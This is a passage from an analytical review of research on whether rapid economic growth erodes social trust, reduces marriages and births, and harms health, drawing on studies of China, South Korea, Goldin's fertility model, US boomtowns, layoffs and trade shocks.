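Trust has fallen during some periods of rapid growth, but no study has shown that the speed of growth was the cause. In South Korea, trust fell while the economy was booming, which fits Polanyi's and Olson's accounts of rapid change loosening social ties. In China, trust stopped falling just as growth peaked, and in West Germany and Italy it rose during their booms after the Second World War. Survey answers about trust are also hard to interpret, especially in China.

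### Who are "most people"?

In the standard survey question on social trust, respondents choose between saying that most people can be trusted and saying that one has to be careful with others. Researchers use the question to measure *general trust*, or trust in strangers and people unlike oneself. They distinguish this from *particular trust*, or trust in relatives, friends and neighbours.

Chinese people report high trust in people generally, but their answers vary widely when a survey specifies whom it means. Ipsos' *30% of adults say most people can be trusted* reports an online survey of 30 countries in which 56 percent of people in China and India said most people can be trusted. These were among the highest shares, and the average was 30 percent. According to *The Invisible threshold of childbearing*, 94 percent of Chinese people trust their acquaintances but only 11 percent trust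 strangers.

Lin (2024) asked 476 Chinese and 318 Japanese students whom they had in mind when they answered the standard trust question. Among the Chinese students, 54 percent had thought of relatives, compared with 16 percent of the Japanese. In both countries, students who thought of relatives gave more trusting answers. This explains only part of the gap between the countries, because among students who had thought only of people in general, the Chinese were still more trusting.

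People may also understand the question differently as their country gets richer. *How General Is Trust in “Most People”?* estimates how wide a circle people in 51 countries have in mind when asked about "most people", and finds that it is narrower in Confucian countries and wider in wealthy ones. *But who are those "most people" that can be trusted* (2013) also finds that economic modernisation widens the circle in Europe.

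Suppose 94 percent of people trust acquaintances, 11 percent trust strangers, and everyone answers a survey question about trust with one of these groups in mind. If 9 in 100 people switched from thinking of acquaintances to thinking of strangers, as they might after moving to a city, measured trust would fall by about 7 points, as much as it fell in China between 1990 and 2007.

### Social ties in China

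Bartolini and Sarracino (2015), in *The Dark Side of Chinese Growth*, used the World Values Survey to track three measures of social ties in China over 17 years. The share of people who said most people can be trusted fell from 62 to 54 percent. The share who took part in at least one group or association fell from 71 to 37 percent. An index of civic norms, based on how unacceptable people find acts such as bribery and tax cheating, fell from 9.5 to 8.8 out of 10.

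They then estimated how much these changes contributed to the fall in life satisfaction by multiplying the change in each measure by the strength of its link with satisfaction. Together, the three changes account for 13.5 percent of the fall, or about 0.1 of the 0.71 points. Trust accounts for only about 0.01 points, because people who trusted others were about 0.14 points more satisfied than people who did not, and the share who trusted others fell by 7.4 percentage points. Nearly all the rest of the 0.1 points comes from weaker civic norms and lower participation.

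Bartolini and Sarracino put more weight on a change in values. They argue that social ties came to matter less for people's satisfaction, and they attribute a further 0.63 points to this. But that figure comes almost entirely from the index of civic norms, and the index's contribution depends on where its scale starts. If the same answers were scored from −9 to 0 instead of from 1 to 10, the contribution would change from a loss of 0.68 points to a gain of about 0.05. The estimate of 0.1 points does not depend on where the scale starts.

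The timing does not suggest that fast growth destroyed trust. The share of people who trusted others had fallen to roughly 53 percent by 2001, and it fell no further by 2007, although growth was much faster in those six years. Among people in the bottom three-tenths of the income scale, trust dropped from 61 to 45 percent by 2001, while in the middle it dropped by only 6 points. Poorer people were losing jobs and health coverage at the time, so insecurity may explain their loss of trust better than growth does.

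Participation and civic norms fit the speed explanation better, because most of their decline came after 2001. But over 70 percent of people in every income group belonged to some association in 2001. If participation really halved within six years, it is odd that life satisfaction rose over the same period. A change in how the survey asked about membership could explain part of the drop.

Evidence from Chinese cities also links trust to mental health. A survey interviewed the same urban residents twice during the 2000s, two years apart. Over that time, they became more satisfied with their economic situation but less trusting and more depressed. Those who lost more trust tended to develop more depressive symptoms. Ageing did not explain the increase in symptoms, because every age group had more of them in the second round.

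This does not show that lost trust caused the symptoms. Depression can make other people seem less trustworthy, and being cheated or laid off could cause both depression and distrust. The survey also did not compare China with a slower-growing country.

### Falling trust among students

Xin and Xin (2017), in *Marketization process predicts trust decline in China*, pooled 82 studies that gave the same trust questionnaire to a total of 34,151 college students. Average scores fell between 1998 and 2011 as markets spread through the economy. *Homo Economicus Belief Inhibits Trust* puts the average at 82 in 1998 and 72 in 2009, on a scale from 25 to 125.

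Xin (2019) argues in *Marketization and interpersonal trust decline in China* that markets encourage people to think of one another as selfish while the rules that would protect them from being cheated are still underdeveloped. Speed matters in this explanation, which resembles Polanyi's argument, because contract law and consumer protection adjust too slowly. An experiment supports the first part of Xin's explanation. In *The effect of financial goal pursuit on trust and trustworthiness*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues prompted Chinese students to think about financial goals and found that this made them less trusting, especially if they were men or came from cities.

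The pooled surveys are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Markets, inequality, migration and internet use all increased over those years, so any of them would appear to predict falling trust. Universities also expanded greatly after 1999, so the students of 2011 came from a much broader section of the population than those of 1998. Later attempts to pool such studies disagree on the direction of the trend. One finds that trust fell by about half a standard deviation from 1998 to 2016, while another finds that it rose by about one standard deviation from 1998 to 2017. The two periods are almost the same, so at least one team must have selected or scored the studies badly.

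Trust among adults as a whole seems to have risen more recently. Gao and Ma (2024), in *Dynamic Changes in Generalized Trust Among the Chinese Public*, analysed answers from 95,283 people between 2003 and 2021. They found that trust increased over time but was lower in generations born after 1975 and lowest among people born around 1990. The students surveyed between 1998 and 2011 belonged to those generations, which could explain why students became less trusting while the country did not.

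However, the surveys asked about trust in strangers until 2005 and in "most people" from 2010, and this change in wording could explain much of the early increase. It does not affect the rise from 2017 to 2021, which came when growth was slower. Separating the effects of age, year and birth year also requires an arbitrary assumption, as in the research on South Korean suicide.

### Rich places and fast-changing places

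In *Socio-Economic Modernization and the “Crisis of Trust” in China*, Steinhardt and Delhey (2020) compared over 1,900 people in 61 counties and found that trust in strangers was substantially higher in more developed counties, while trust in family and acquaintances was no lower. They measured the two kinds of trust separately, which avoided the ambiguity of asking about "most people." These results count against the claim that economic development destroys trust, but they are hard to reconcile with Xin and Xin's finding that people trust less in provinces where markets are more developed.

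A county can be highly developed without changing quickly, so this comparison is weak evidence about speed. The closest thing to a test of speed is a 2013 study by de Bliek, which Steinhardt and Delhey describe. Across 34 formerly communist countries, trust was higher where more of the population was urban, but lower where the urban population was growing faster. People might therefore trust one another less while their country is urbanising and more once it has finished.

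But this result has the same weakness as the unhappy growth paradox. Countries that urbanised faster were more rural until recently, so people there may trust each other less because courts, schools and police have had less time to develop.

Trends within countries are mixed too. The table gives rounded figures from the World Values Survey for the share of people who say most people can be trusted.

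| Country | Period | Economy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1982–1996 | Fast growth | 38% → 30% |
| South Korea | 1996–2018 | Crisis, then slower growth | 30% → 27% in 2010 → 33% |
| China | 1990–2001 | Fast growth, with mass layoffs later | 62% → 53% |
| China | 2001–2007 | Faster growth | 53% → 54% |
| China | 2007–2018 | Slowing growth | 54% → over 60% |
| Russia | 1990–1995 | Collapse | Over a third → about a quarter |
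| Russia | 1995–2017 | Further decline, fast recovery, then slow growth | About a quarter at both ends |

South Korea best fits the idea that fast growth weakens trust, because most of the fall in trust came before the 1997 crisis. But the country was also moving from military rule to democracy, and people may have become more willing to criticise one another. In Russia, trust fell during the collapse, and there was no recovery or further lasting fall during the fast growth of the 2000s. Steinhardt and Delhey also point to the United States, where trust has declined since the 1970s as inequality rose, although the economy grew much more slowly than China's.

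### Growth, trust and satisfaction in 46 countries

Changes in trust, whatever their cause, may affect how much people benefit from growth. Mikucka, Sarracino and Dubrow (2017), in *When Does Economic Growth Improve Life Satisfaction*, combined 173 national surveys from 46 countries between 1981 and 2012, with about 224,000 respondents. In rich countries, growth was clearly associated with rising life satisfaction only when trust increased and income inequality did not. In developing countries, growth had no clear link with satisfaction, whatever happened to trust.

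For a country of average wealth that was never communist and where inequality stays the same, Mikucka and colleagues' estimates imply that a doubling of income goes with an extra 0.17 points of satisfaction on the 10-point scale if trust rises as much as in their most favourable scenario. If trust falls as much as in their least favourable one, satisfaction barely changes when income doubles. In formerly communist countries after 1995, a doubling went with a gain of about 1.2 points, probably because many people were regaining what they had lost in the collapse of the early 1990s, which the estimates leave out.

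The evidence for the role of trust is weaker than these figures suggest. When the researchers excluded surveys from 2007 onwards, in case the financial crisis had distorted the results, the effect disappeared in countries of average wealth and remained only in richer ones.

The study also measures the amount of growth, not its speed. For each survey, it compares a country's GDP per person with that country's average over the whole period. If income doubles between two surveys, the change counts the same whether it took 10 years or 25.

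None of these studies separates the speed of growth from inequality, migration and corruption. Mikucka and colleagues allow for inequality but not for migration or corruption. Gao and Ma include migration, but they write in their summary that it raised trust, while the effect in their table is negative. Comparisons between countries are unlikely to settle the matter, because countries with high trust also tend to be wealthy, equal and well governed, as Delhey and Newton found in *Social Trust* (2004), which covered 60 countries.

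Some evidence suggests that the quality of government affects trust separately from growth. *How does political trust affect social trust* (2012) concludes that Chinese villagers trust other people more if they trust their local officials. To rule out the possibility that trusting other people leads villagers to trust officials, the researchers used the share of war veterans in each village, which they expected to affect trust in officials but not trust between villagers directly. That assumption is doubtful, since veterans may also be unusually trusting or organise village life. But if the conclusion is right, corrupt officials could weaken trust during a boom even if the growth did no harm.

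### Could trust make fast change easier to bear?

Weaker ties between people could also speed up growth, according to a theory by the economists Stefano Bartolini and Luigi Bonatti that Mikucka and colleagues describe. When a grandmother no longer looks after the children, the parents pay for a nursery, and GDP rises. The parents then work longer to afford it and have less time for neighbours and friends, who in turn have to buy more of the help they used to get for free. If the theory is right, some of the harm that seems to result from fast growth would actually be helping to cause it.

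Trust could also protect people when change is fast. Hirschman and Rothschild's tunnel effect depends on people believing that those who get ahead have not cheated them. Stuckler and colleagues found that mass privatisation had a weaker link with deaths where more people belonged to social organisations. This may not show that trust protected people, because membership is not the same as trust, and high membership may simply have been more common in central Europe, where deaths rose little.

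A proper test would measure trust before a shock and then compare the damage the same shock did in places with higher and lower trust. It would also need to distinguish general from particular trust, because they may protect people in different ways. Someone who relies mainly on relatives can manage well if one of them loses a job. If two brothers at the same factory lose their jobs five years apart, each can support the other in turn, but if the factory closes and both lose their jobs in the same month, neither can. So fast job losses could do more harm than slow ones even if people trust each other as much as before.

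## Does rapid change lead to fewer marriages and births?

Rapid change may lead to fewer marriages and births, but nobody has clearly separated its effect from those of religion, family law and rising incomes. Claudia Goldin, who makes the best-known argument that it does, thinks births fell furthest where women's opportunities changed faster than men's expectations of family life. This fits the countries she chose, but in a wider comparison, faster-growing countries do not have fewer births than others with the same income. Low birth rates also don't necessarily mean that people are unhappy.

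### Twelve countries in two groups

Goldin's *Babies and the Macroeconomy* (2024, published in Economica in 2025) compares six rich countries that grew fairly steadily over the past century with six that stagnated until the 1950s or 1960s and then grew very fast. The table's housework ranges come from *Economic Growth, Cultural Traditions, and Declining Fertility* (2025), a summary by NBER, the American research organisation that issued the paper.

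| | Steady growth | Stagnation, then fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Denmark, France, Germany, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States | Greece, Italy, Japan, Portugal, South Korea, Spain |
| Rural share of the population, 1960 → 2023 | 29% → 16% | 50% → 21% |
| Total fertility rate, about 1970 | About 2 to 2.5 | About 2 to 4.5 |
| Total fertility rate, 2022 | About 1.5 to 1.8 | About 0.8 to 1.4 |
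| Extra unpaid work women do each day, compared with men | 0.8 to 1.7 hours | At least 2.5 hours |

The two groups swapped places in the 1980s. Goldin attributes this to how suddenly people moved from isolated, tradition-bound rural communities into cities with modern markets and more individual freedom, not to the growth rate alone. In South Korea, incomes roughly quadrupled between 1960 and 1980 as families moved to the cities. Daughters in these families could get degrees and jobs their mothers never had, while sons gained more from keeping the old arrangement, in which a wife did the housework.

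Across the twelve countries, fertility is lower by about 0.19 births per woman for each extra hour a day that women spend on unpaid work compared with men. The link is almost the same across a set of 20 countries, where this gap accounts for 39 percent of the variation in fertility. Small families are unlikely to have caused the large gaps, because having fewer children should reduce women's work at home. But a country can have unequal housework for reasons unrelated to how fast its economy grew.

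### Goldin's model, step by step

In Goldin's model, people inherit an idea of the right family size from their parents' generation. At 20 they also form a preference based on current conditions. The number of children they want combines the two:

children wanted = (inherited norm)^α × (present norm)^(1 − α)

The weight on the past, α, is larger for men because they benefit more from tradition. Each generation's norm falls as its income rises, at a rate set by δ:

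norm = income^(−δ)

Dividing the number men want by the number women want gives:

men's number / women's number = (present income / parents' income)^(δ × (α for men − α for women))

So the more incomes grow between generations, the more couples disagree. If incomes do not grow, or if men and women give tradition the same weight, couples agree.

Couples then settle on a number between the two:

births = λ × men's number + (1 − λ) × women's number

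Here λ is the time a husband spends on housework and care divided by the time his wife spends. The couple have the number of children he wants if he does as much as she does (λ = 1), and the number she wants if he does none (λ = 0).

Suppose two countries quadruple their incomes, one within a single generation and the other over two. The norm is 3 children at the starting income, 2.1 when income has doubled and 1.5 at the end. Men weigh the inherited and present norms equally, while women consider only the present one. Women in both countries then want 1.5 children. Men want 2.1 in the fast country but only 1.8 in the slow one, where their parents had already got used to smaller families.

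If husbands do half as much housework as their wives in both countries, couples have 1.8 children in the fast country and 1.6 in the slow one. At the same final income, faster growth leads to more births in this model because men's ideas date from a poorer time. The fast country has fewer births only if men there also do less at home. If λ is 0.2 in the fast country and 0.8 in the slow one, couples have about 1.6 and 1.7 children, respectively.

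Goldin acknowledges that much depends on how couples settle their disagreements, and suggests that a husband's share of housework depends on what his father did. That assumption is reasonable, but the equations do not derive the sharing of housework from the speed of growth. The prediction that fast growth lowers births therefore comes from the added assumption about fathers.

The theory is also flexible about timing. Incomes in Spain more than tripled between the early 1950s and 1975 and then roughly doubled by 2000, yet births fell to very low levels in the second, slower period. Goldin argues that women in the first generation did not yet have the education and jobs to break with tradition. This may well be true, but twelve countries are too few to test a theory that allows a delay of a generation.

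### Too few modern men

The model in Hwang's *Housewife, “Gold Miss,” and Equal* (2016) isolates speed more cleanly. "Gold Miss" is a South Korean term for a well-educated, well-paid woman who has reached her thirties without marrying. In the model, men who grew up around housewives want a wife who does the housework, while men who grew up around educated women are willing to share it or pay someone else to do it. Educated women will marry either kind of man unless they earn enough to prefer living alone to marrying the first kind.

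Suppose the share of women with degrees rises from 10 to 50 percent in one generation in country A, while country B takes two generations, reaching 30 percent after the first. When the share reaches 50 percent, 10 percent of men in A have mothers with degrees, compared with 30 percent in B. Suppose also that the other men are traditional, that couples meet at random, and that 40 percent of female graduates earn enough to turn down a traditional man. Then 36 percent of female graduates stay single in A and 28 percent in B. Women's education and pay are the same in both countries, so the eight-point difference comes from the speed of change. It should shrink once educated mothers have raised the next generation of sons, but that could take a long time if many educated women never have children.

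Hwang found support for parts of this account. In Japan, men whose mothers had a job or a degree held more equal views about the roles of husbands and wives. In the United States, US-born men from Asian immigrant families did about three hours more housework a week than those born abroad. Among Korean and Japanese women living in the United States, graduates were as likely to be married as other women, unlike in South Korea and Japan. None of these findings tests whether the speed of economic change matters. Hwang notes that the ideal test would vary how fast wages grow in otherwise similar countries and wait for generations, which nobody can do.

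The number of women involved also limits how much the model can explain. Among women born in the 1970s, graduates were 14 percentage points less likely than other women to have ever married in Hong Kong, but only 5 points less likely in Japan and South Korea. If half of all women are graduates, a 5-point gap lowers the overall share who marry by 2.5 points. Childlessness among South Korean women rose by more than 10 points across the 1970s birth cohorts, so women without degrees must also have had fewer children, or none, for some other reason.

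### Do other countries fit?

Goldin (2025) explains in *The Downside of Fertility* that the twelve countries were chosen for their fertility rates. They illustrate the theory well but are a poor test of it, because the selection could leave out countries that grew fast and kept higher birth rates. Ireland, for example, is a traditionally Catholic country that grew very quickly in the 1990s and still had a total fertility rate of about 2 in 2010.

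Germany is hard to place in either group. Goldin counts it as a steady grower, but the economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that GDP per person grew by about 5 percent a year in both West Germany and Italy between 1950 and 1973. Germany's fertility rate was only about 1.4 for most of the period from the mid-1970s to 2010, so it could support the idea that fast growth lowers births. But Germany was already industrial before its boom, so it did not go through the sudden change from village to city life that Goldin emphasises.

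Robert VerBruggen ran a wider test in *Does the Pace of Economic Growth Affect Fertility Rates?* for the Institute for Family Studies, using countries with a GDP per person of at least $10,000 in 2022. He related each country's fertility rate to its income in 2022 and its growth since 1950, all in logarithms. The coefficient on income was −0.22, so a country twice as rich had about 14 percent fewer births per woman. The coefficient on growth was −0.01, and if there were no real link, one at least this strong would arise by chance 81 percent of the time (p = 0.81). At that estimate, if two countries had the same income in 2022 but one's had multiplied ten times as much since 1950, that country would have only about 2 percent fewer births per woman.

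The result is so imprecise that a difference of 10 or even 20 percent would be hard to rule out. It also treats 72 years of growth as a whole, so a country that grew steadily counts the same as one that stagnated for decades and then boomed, and Goldin's theory is about the second kind. VerBruggen adds that some fast-growing countries may not have gone through the social upheaval Goldin describes. Still, if rapid growth were one of the main causes of very low fertility, the data would probably show some sign of it.

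Religion and family tradition could explain the low birth rates in Goldin's fast-growing group even without fast growth, as VerBruggen points out. The group's four European countries are Catholic or Orthodox, and Japan and South Korea have strong traditions of duty to parents and ancestors. Goldin treats these traditions as a reason why men hold on to the past. Comparing the twelve countries cannot show which explanation is right, because those with the strongest family traditions are mostly the ones that grew fastest.

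Latin America's experience suggests that birth rates can fall sharply without an economic boom. According to Americas Quarterly's *Latin America’s Fertility Decline is Accelerating. No One’s Certain Why*, Uruguay's fertility rate fell from 2.0 to 1.27 in seven years, and the rates in Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba and Jamaica fell to about 1.3. None of these countries had just had growth like South Korea's. Women's employment can also rise without a boom. *Why has Latin American female employment risen in the absence of growth?* attributes the increase to housing that a husband's wage no longer covers and to weaker religious pressure on women to stay at home. A mismatch between men and women could still have contributed to the fall in births, but fast growth would not be the cause.

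### Late or fast?

Countries that grew fast also tended to start late, and the late start alone could explain their lower birth rates today. A decade before Goldin, Anderson and Kohler (2015), in *Demographic Transition Revisited*, linked low fertility to both the timing and the pace of development. They point out that the countries that industrialised first had a similar conflict between work and family in the early 20th century, before family roles became more equal. Nearly half of female university graduates in the United States and Australia at that time never had children, and women born around 1901 in several northern European countries had too few daughters to replace themselves.

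If every country goes through this stage, the late starters may not have finished it. Slower growth would then have postponed the fall in births instead of preventing it. To find an effect of speed, researchers would have to compare countries at the same stage and see whether births fall further in those that grow faster.

Anderson and Kohler expect the conflict to ease partly through the marriage market. When births fall, each year's group of women is smaller than the group of slightly older men they usually marry, so women can hold out for a husband who shares the work. In 1955 Sweden had 1.11 men aged 25 to 30 for every woman aged 20 to 25, while Japan had 0.89 and South Korea 0.67. Women in the late developers should have gained the same advantage once birth rates there had been low for long enough.

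Newer research suggests that low birth rates may themselves speed up growth. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) found that countries with lower birth rates later had faster growth in output per worker. They argue that a shortage of young workers encourages firms to adopt labour-saving technology. A fall in births also raises income per person more directly, since each worker supports fewer children. Fast growth and low birth rates could therefore occur together even if growth had no effect on births.

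Goldin (2026), in *The Rise of Female Autonomy and the Decline of Fertility*, uses the same idea of mismatch to explain why American graduates had fewer children from the 1970s. The United States is one of the countries that grew steadily, so mismatch does not require a sudden boom. Some researchers doubt that more equal homes raise births at all. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Second Demographic Transition Is Here* calls the supposed benefit of equality spurious and says the evidence for it came almost entirely from the Nordic countries. The pattern across Goldin's 20 countries extends beyond the Nordic countries, but it comes from a single comparison and does not show what would happen to births if men in one country did more at home.

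### Births in South Korea

South Korea had the most extreme growth and the most extreme fall in births. Women there had about six children each in the late 1950s, three around 1980 and just over one in 2005. The average fell to a record low of 0.72 in 2023, then rose to 0.75 in 2024. The government contributed to the early decline by campaigning for smaller families from the 1960s.

The timing gives Goldin's theory some support. Between 1995 and 2005, the share of women aged 25 to 34 with some higher education rose from 24 to 51 percent, and employment among women in their late twenties rose from 48 to 68 percent. Their husbands had grown up with parents who married in a much poorer and more traditional country. But births fell by about another third after 2005, when growth was slower and women's opportunities were no longer so new.

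Anderson and Kohler predicted in 2015 that attitudes in countries such as South Korea would soon change and that births would recover. South Korean women born after the country's fertility rate dropped below 2 in the mid-1980s were by then old enough to marry, and should have had the stronger bargaining position the theory describes. But the rate fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023. Attitudes may be changing even more slowly than Anderson and Kohler expected, or something else may be holding births down.

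Work and money are likely causes. Lee (2026), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Population, Aging, and the Economy*, describes research showing that South Korean women who have a child mostly stop working rather than cut their hours, which suggests that employers offer little flexibility. Marriage has fallen most steeply among men with less education and income, who may not be able to afford housing. Goldin's mismatch might still play a part, since poorer men who want a traditional wife have little to offer a woman with her own salary. But cheaper housing and flexible jobs might help these couples even before attitudes change.

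### When fewer births mean lower wellbeing

A low birth rate does not mean people are unhappy. In Hwang's model, a woman stays single because she prefers it to the marriage on offer, and she is better off than if she had to marry for money. In Uruguay, women aged 15 to 24 accounted for about half of the recent fall in births, and free or cheap contraceptive implants helped some of them avoid unwanted pregnancies.

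Low fertility can reflect lower wellbeing if people have fewer children than they hoped, or if they end up lonely or without help in old age. Some people do seem to be missing out on families they wanted. *Socioeconomic differentials in fertility in South Korea* reports that the desire for marriage and children in East Asia has been fairly stable, even though attitudes to women's work have changed. In Harvard Gazette's *Need to boost population?*, Goldin says that countries with very rapid gains in living standards "are probably at sub-optimal birthrates".

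Childlessness is a better guide here than the total fertility rate, which delayed births can push down. About 28 percent of Japanese women born in the mid-1970s had no children by age 44, compared with 13 percent of Swedish women and 10 percent of American women born around the same time. These figures include women who never wanted children. To measure the harm, researchers would have to ask people in their forties whether they have the family they wanted and how satisfied they are with life, then compare the answers from fast-changing and slow-changing countries at the same income.

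Any such harm would also have to be weighed against what women gained from the change. In the example of countries A and B, graduates in B are more likely to find a husband they want, but it took a generation longer for half of B's women to have degrees.

### Divorce in China

Births in China are a poor test of the effects of rapid change because the government restricted them for decades. Divorce, however, rose steeply after the market reforms. According to the Ministry of Civil Affairs, there were about 0.2 divorces per 1,000 people in 1978, 1.0 in 2000, 2.0 in 2010 and 3.4 in 2019. The increase was largest in the 2010s, when growth was slowing, so the figures don't suggest that marriages broke up most when the economy grew fastest. Strain from the boom could still have led to divorces later, since migration had separated many couples and exposed them to new ways of living.

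Changes in the law had a large effect on the divorce rate. Until 2003, couples who agreed to divorce needed a letter from an employer or neighbourhood committee, which many were embarrassed to request. After the government dropped this rule, divorce became quick and private. In 2021 the government introduced a 30-day waiting period, and the rate fell from 3.1 to 2.0. The economy and people's feelings about their marriages cannot have changed enough in a year to explain the drop. Some couples also divorced only on paper, to get around limits on how many homes a family could buy.

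Wives brought more than 70 percent of the divorce cases that reached Chinese courts in 2016 and 2017, according to the Supreme People's Court. The rise in divorce may have improved life for many of these women, because those with their own wages could afford to leave. Their children may have felt differently. Divorce statistics don't measure how the women or their children fared afterward.

### Whose pay changes

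Studies of local economies in the United States avoid many of the problems of comparing countries. *When Work Disappears* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2019) compared areas whose factories faced different amounts of competition from imports, mostly Chinese, between 1990 and 2014. Where competition reduced young men's earnings relative to women's, fewer young women married or had children. A larger share of mothers were unmarried, more children lived in poor single-parent homes, and more young men died.

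Competition that mainly hit women's jobs did not reduce marriage in the same way. If upheaval alone kept people from starting families, it should have done so whichever jobs disappeared. A better explanation is that men became less attractive as husbands, which could happen slowly as well as quickly. In a town where factory work declines for twenty years, a young man may never get the steady job that would have made him attractive to marry.

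A boom in men's jobs does not always lead to more marriages. Kearney and Wilson (2018), in *Male Earnings, Marriageable Men, and Nonmarital Fertility*, studied American areas where fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas from rock, suddenly raised the pay of men without degrees. Births increased among both married and unmarried women, but marriage did not. During a coal boom in Appalachia in the 1970s, both marriage and births to married couples had increased. Both booms were sudden, so the results probably differed because having children without marrying had become more acceptable.

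The fracking result also shows that sudden growth doesn't always reduce births. In Goldin's terms, the boom gave men more money without giving women many new reasons to turn down a traditional family. That makes it different from the change in South Korea, and it provides little evidence about what happens when women's opportunities grow quickly.

Neither American study separates the speed of change from its size, because the areas that changed faster over a given period also changed more. A clearer test would compare areas that lost a given number of men's jobs over five years with areas that lost the same number over twenty. Researchers would have to follow people into their forties, since couples may only postpone a wedding or a baby after a sudden shock, while a long decline could leave some waiting until it is too late.

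## What do local booms and sudden closures show?

Local evidence suggests that whether people gain or lose work matters more than how fast it happens. In small towns in the American West, wellbeing fell during energy booms and then recovered, whereas men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs were still dying at a higher rate 20 years later. But nearly all the job losses in these studies were sudden, so slower losses might have hurt less. In the closest thing to a test, a gradual trade shock and a more abrupt one raised death rates by about the same amount per job lost.

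### Why places within one country make a cleaner test

Towns in the same country share laws and survey methods, and researchers can compare far more towns than countries. Only about a dozen countries have had very long booms, whereas American researchers often divide the United States into 741 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that approximate local labour markets. In the same year, one zone may be short of workers while another loses its biggest factory, so researchers can compare rapid gains with rapid losses.

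Local comparisons can mislead because healthy people may leave a declining town, which makes those who remain look sicker. They also miss anything that affects the whole country equally. Finkelstein and colleagues mention the stock market crash of October 2008, which immediately led older Americans to report worse mental health. If rapid change unsettles a whole society, as Durkheim thought, comparing its towns will miss much of the harm.

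### The Gillette syndrome

An oil boom in the 1960s nearly tripled the population of Gillette, a small town in Wyoming's ranching country, and a coal boom followed in the 1970s. The psychologist ElDean Kohrs described the social effects at a scientific meeting in 1974, and "Gillette syndrome" became a general name for the troubles of energy boomtowns. Gulliford (1991) quotes a description of the town's "drunkenness, anomie, mental discord, suicide attempts and teenage rebellion", which includes Durkheim's term "anomie".

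Gulliford's explanation is closer to Polanyi's. Nineteenth-century gold and silver camps grew up far from any settlement, but the boomtowns of the 1970s had been quiet communities of farmers and ranchers, with old public services that could not cope with the newcomers. Suppose two towns each need three years to plan and build a school. If one grows by 3 percent a year and the other by 15 percent, the first has 9 percent more people when its school opens and the second has 52 percent more. Both towns may end up the same size with the same number of schools, but the faster-growing one spends years with overcrowded classrooms.

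The early evidence for the syndrome was poor. Freudenburg (2011) quotes a well-known critique, which concluded that the belief in social disruption rested on "undocumented assertions" and "questionable interpretations of evidence". According to Wilson (2012), even Kohrs's wife essentially refuted the idea in her 1978 doctoral dissertation.

Population growth makes the effects of a boom harder to measure. If a town of 3,000 has six suicide attempts a year and a town of 9,000 has eighteen, the rate is the same. Rates of problems such as drinking and fighting can also rise without anyone changing their behaviour, because many newcomers are young men living away from their families, who tend to drink and fight more wherever they are. And without a survey from before the boom, researchers have to rely on residents' memories of how friendly the town used to be.

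Following the same places over many years avoids some of these problems. Smith, Krannich and Hunter (2001), in *Growth, decline, stability, and disruption*, tracked four rural communities in the West and found that wellbeing fell during the boom and then recovered. This is consistent with a temporary speed effect, where the strain fades once housing, services and friendships catch up. The recovery could also partly reflect who stayed, since residents who hated the changed town had years to leave.

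Fracking has brought similar worries to other rural areas. Headwaters Economics lists rapid industrialisation, an uneven split of costs and benefits, conflict between residents, and psychological stress among the risks. It considers rural places especially exposed because they have few workers and services to spare. But the list doesn't measure actual harm. Drilling also brings noise, heavy traffic and fears about polluted water, so distress near the wells would be weak evidence about the effect of the speed of growth. A better test would compare areas where companies drilled a given number of wells over three years with areas where they drilled the same number over fifteen.

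### Men who lost long-held jobs

Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched wage records from Pennsylvania with national death records up to 2006. They studied men who had worked for the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. They counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and, the year after he left, his old firm's workforce was at least 30 percent below its peak.

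In the year after losing their jobs, these men died at a rate 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. The gap narrowed but was still 10 to 15 percent after 20 years. If that gap lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier. Losing a job close to retirement made little difference.

Employers may lay off their least healthy workers first, which would also produce more deaths among men who lost their jobs. To check this, Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole firms, counting the men who kept their jobs together with those who lost them. The results were consistent with their main finding, so the layoffs themselves probably caused the extra deaths.

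Lower pay seems to be a large part of the reason. Displacement cut the men's long-run earnings by 15 to 20 percent. Based on the link between earnings and death rates, this loss could account for half to three-quarters of the lasting increase in deaths, and less stable earnings could account for another fifth to a quarter. Studies in Europe, where job loss usually reduces pay less and many countries have universal health insurance, give mixed results. Swedish men had higher death rates for up to four years after their workplaces closed, but a Finnish study found no such effect.

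If lower pay causes much of the harm, the speed of job losses could matter by affecting what work people can find next. Pennsylvania had a severe recession in the early 1980s, when many laid-off men were competing for few vacancies. Sullivan and von Wachter acknowledge that this may have made their estimates higher than normal, but they don't compare men who lost their jobs at the same time as many others with men who lost them when other employers were hiring.

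### Imports, car plants and overdoses

In October 2000, Congress made low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent, which exposed some American counties to much more competition from China than others. Until then, the tariffs had stayed low only because the president and Congress renewed the arrangement each year. Without renewal, many would have jumped to levels set in 1930. The rates that importers paid hardly changed, but companies could now build supply chains in China without fearing a sudden increase.

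*Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (Pierce and Schott, 2018) measured each county's exposure by the size of the tariff threat that had protected its industries, weighted by how many people worked in them in 1990. After 2000, drug overdose deaths rose by 2 to 3 per 100,000 more in a county three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking than in one a quarter of the way up. This difference is large compared with the average county rate of 5 per 100,000 in 2000. Before 2000, exposure had no clear link with overdoses. The increase was mainly among working-age white people, and there was little sign of an increase in suicide or alcohol-related liver disease.

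Pierce and Schott suggest that the change did more harm because it was abrupt and many workers had to find new jobs within a short time. This is plausible, but the policy took effect everywhere on the same date, so the more exposed counties faced a larger shock rather than a faster one.

Car-plant closures are even more sudden. Companies typically closed plants within one or two years of announcing the decision, often with little warning. Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality*, studied 112 manufacturing counties near car plants that were open in 1999. In 29 of these counties, a plant in the same commuting zone closed between 2002 and 2009.

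Before the closures, opioid deaths had followed similar trends in the counties with and without a closure. Five years afterwards, the rate among adults aged 18 to 65 had risen by 8.6 per 100,000 more in the counties with a closure than in those without (95 percent range 2.6 to 14.6). The rate in the counties without a closure was then about 12 per 100,000. White men aged 18 to 34 had the largest increase, at 20.1 per 100,000. The gap between the two groups of counties widened for five years and then levelled off.

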